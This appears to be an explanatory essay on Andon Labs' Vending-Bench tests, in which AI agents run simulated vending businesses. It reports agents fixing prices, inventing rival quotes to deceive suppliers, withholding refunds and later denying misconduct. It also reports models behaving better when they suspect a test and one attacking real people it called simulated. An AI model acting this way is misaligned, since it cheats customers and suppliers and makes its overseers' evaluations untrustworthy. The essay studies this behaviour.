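The models in *Moloch's Bargain* wrote single messages, whereas Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has models run a simulated business for a year. The original version, *Vending-Bench* (2025), mainly tested whether a model could cope with running the business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its stock as delivered before it had arrived, looked for a support team that did not exist and announced that the business was closing.

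Later models handle such tasks well enough for their conduct to matter. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and answers complaints across 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers may demand refunds at any time. The agent is told that its primary goal is to maximise profits and that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance. BusinessDay reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it takes.

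In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. The agents in a July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

### Fixing the price of a drink

In that month's games, all the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Reece (2026) quotes this account from TechCrunch.

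Suppose three sellers share 300 customers, who all buy the cheapest drink. If all three charge $2.15, each makes 100 × $0.65 = $65. A seller who drops to $2.14 takes every customer and makes 300 × $0.64 = $192. If the others cut their prices too, the price soon falls towards the $1.50 each drink costs them, and nobody makes much. The sellers therefore share an interest in high prices, but each has a reason to undercut the others.

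Selling against rivals is a mixed-motive setting, like racing, but the norms on cooperation differ. Racing drivers are expected to act on their shared interest in avoiding crashes, while the law forbids sellers from acting together on their shared interest in high prices, because their customers would pay more. Training an agent to cooperate better with its rivals could therefore make it drive more safely but also make it more likely to collude on prices.

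GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct is hard to grade for the same reason. Its offence was proposing the price floor. Undercutting that floor broke a promise to the other agents, but it also lowered the price customers paid for a drink, which is the kind of outcome competition law is meant to protect.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

Several models described price agreements as wrong before making them. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later proposed price floors and ways to divide up products (TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven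 AI Risks*).

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 considered whether collusion was something it would "get reported for", decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised its main drinks prices by about 34%. When it declined to collude, it also seemed to do so to avoid a penalty. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused to collude on the ground that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

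A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of why it acts, and Andon Labs chose these passages from very long runs. Still, they show that Fable 5 knew the rule and used that knowledge to look for a more respectable name for the same agreement. This suggests that teaching a model to recognise a breach is not enough to make it comply.

It is less certain how often this happened. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to it, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. However, Andon Labs found that the proportion of emails about coordination was more than twice as high for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8.

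### Suppliers and customers

Claude Opus 4.6 falsely told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered only from that firm, and got a 40% discount, according to the unofficial site Claude World. In its review of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later (Futurism).

Models also get prices wrong by accident, so Andon Labs needed a way to tell lies from mistakes. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This tests for dishonesty better than looking for numbers missing from a source, though it will miss lies that leave no trace in the reasoning.

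By this standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied when it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 per soda elsewhere. It was paying $1.35, and its current supplier had refused its request for the $1.00 price. The new supplier matched the $1.00. At 100 sodas a week, the lie would save about $1,800 a year, a large sum for a business that ended the year with $9,235 on average.

Withholding refunds saved much less. Over six Arena games, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 and GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655, or about $110 a game. GPT-5.6 Sol still won, finishing with around $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and effort because there was no clear penalty.

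### The models of late 2026

Andon Labs' September results cover most of the strongest models of that month. The balances are averages from games that each model played alone.

| Model | Final balance | Price agreements | Treatment of suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Not reported | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
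| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games | Invented rival quotes, paid almost no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | None; rejected the idea about 30 times | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

The most profitable model was also the most honest. In April, GPT-5.5 had likewise beaten Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive cited in Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*. Fable 5, the only model in its Arena games to start price agreements, finished last. A lie can increase profit in a single negotiation, but these models differ far more in how well they run the business than in what they gain from cheating.

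An honest agent can still be incompetent. Opus 4.8 had dropped its predecessors' deceptive tactics, but it sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did and paid honest ones roughly twice as much.

Claude Fable 5.2 did worse than its general ability would suggest. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported in November that it ranked 12th. It missed wholesale discounts by placing small orders, and it haggled weakly. It also recalled the paper about the test and identified customer complaints as possible exam questions and a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap.

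The developers' own reports give a different impression of some of these models. TechFeed reports that Anthropic announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, around the same time that the model was joining cartels in the Arena. Both findings can be true, because an average over many kinds of test can be low even if a model behaves badly in the few where it competes for money and can email its rivals. A company that plans to use a model for buying and selling would learn more from those few tests than from the average.

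### Did the models think it was real?

Lying to a simulated supplier harms nobody, and the models often knew or suspected that the business was simulated. Fable 5 said it could reasonably skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Misconduct in these simulations therefore doesn't show that the models would behave the same way in a real business.

Andon Labs' co-founder replies that the comparison with a player is weaker for models, because it is less clear that they can reliably tell a simulation from reality (*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*). The Rusty Claw's *Am I in a (cheap) simulation?* collects cases that support his view, including one in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people while calling them simulated. A model that behaves well only towards people it believes are real becomes unsafe when it mistakes real people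 for simulated ones.

A model can also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task built to tempt it. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

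A vending agent that believed nobody in the simulation was real would have less reason to be considerate, while one that believed its manners were being graded would have more. The agents could have held either belief, or both at different times, so their conduct could look worse or better than it would in a real shop. Neither belief fully explains Opus 5.5's record, because it refused cartels but still lied to suppliers, and a model performing for an examiner would presumably have stopped lying too.

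Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, its report on testing the model, shows how common the problem has become. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell which way to adjust the other results.

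### Did the instructions allow it?

An agent told that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance gets no credit for honesty or for paying refunds, so the test is partly to blame for how the agent behaves. But Andon Labs would have learned less about how agents respond to temptation if it had removed the incentive to misbehave.

The instruction sets a goal without permitting every means of reaching it. Employers give shop managers similar instructions, and a sales target would not excuse a manager who fixed prices. The models did not treat the instruction as unlimited permission either. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, and Opus 5.5 kept refusing to collude under the same kind of scoring.

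Andon Labs tentatively suggests that Fable 5's limits depended more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm it would do. Another possibility is that the model's training data contained more condemnation of insurance fraud than of bluffing. An experiment could separate these explanations by making price agreements easy to detect and insurance fraud hard to detect, then checking whether the model's choices switched.

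### Clear breaches and hard bargaining

Business also has an ethos in D'Agostino's sense. Albert Carr argued in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" (1968) that business resembles poker, where a player who bluffs within the rules does nothing wrong. A buyer who says "I can't go above a dollar" when he can is bluffing about his limit, and few sellers would be shocked.

An invented quote goes further because it is a false statement of fact about someone else's price. American courts have sometimes held people liable for this. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corporation* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had allegedly made up a rival offer to raise the rent. Yet many buyers invent quotes and would be surprised to hear it called fraud.

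Under American law and ordinary business custom, the conduct in the vending games divides roughly like this:

| Conduct | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Agreeing on a minimum price, or on who sells what | Clear breach, even if somebody later cheats on the agreement |
| Saying that a refund is on its way and not sending it | Clear breach |
| Selling stock after promising to withdraw it | Broken promise; more serious if the stock is unsafe |
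| Keeping goods that a supplier forgot to charge for | The buyer still owes for what it ordered; goods sent by mistake are less clear |
| Inventing a rival supplier's quote | A lie that can amount to fraud, but a common one |
| Refusing a refund | Depends on whether the product was faulty and what the seller had promised |
| Charging a desperate rival a high price | Usually legal, though many people would think it harsh |
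| Matching or undercutting prices that anyone can see | Legal if there is no agreement |

The last row matters because an agent can raise prices without agreeing to anything. Fable 5 once refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its rivals' prices (NeuronFeed). Human shopkeepers are generally allowed to match prices too. But Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on GPT-4 could settle on high prices without messaging each other or being told to collude. Customers then pay about what they would under a cartel, even though no one has broken the rule against price agreements.

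The hard-bargaining argument therefore covers some of the conduct but not the price agreements, which are the best-documented breaches. Lying to suppliers is the main disputed case. It seems reasonable to hold models to a stricter standard than Carr's poker players, because one model may negotiate for thousands of businesses at once. If it lied about rival quotes, suppliers would soon learn to ignore any quote it mentioned, which would hurt buyers who had a real one.

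### Written principles and training

El and Zou's models had a written instruction to be truthful, but flagged content mostly increased anyway, so the instruction was not enough under that training. The experiment can't show whether the instruction helped at all, because every version included it.

Anthropic also asks its Claude models, in a written constitution, to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested. Their conduct in the vending games has nonetheless improved in some versions and worsened in others. Opus 4.8 dropped most of the deception that Andon Labs had found in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but some of it returned in Fable 5. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game, and Opus 5.5 joined none. Training can evidently change this behaviour a good deal between versions, but the results don't show which change in training was responsible.

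The rivals changed as well. Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which itself proposed a price floor, while Opus 5.5 faced two models that did not collude. Opus 5.5's roughly thirty refusals suggest that the change in rivals does not fully explain the difference in behavior. It would still be useful to test Opus 5.5 against Opus 5, much as GT Sophy's engineers tested their agents against unfamiliar drivers.

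Fish and colleagues found that small changes to the wording of their pricing agents' instructions substantially altered how high prices went. A natural next test is to run the same Arena games with and without a sentence telling the agents to obey competition law, and then repeat both versions with a regulator who reads some of their emails. If the sentence worked only with the regulator present, the agents would be responding to the risk of being caught, as Opus 4.8 seemed to.

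A recent trial with real money added written rules. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, and banned unsolicited sales messages. All 15 businesses lost money, and Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 total sales. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it lost the least, though it sold nothing. With so few sales, the agents had little opportunity to refuse refunds, so the trial provides almost no evidence yet about whether they would follow the rules once they had a profit to protect.
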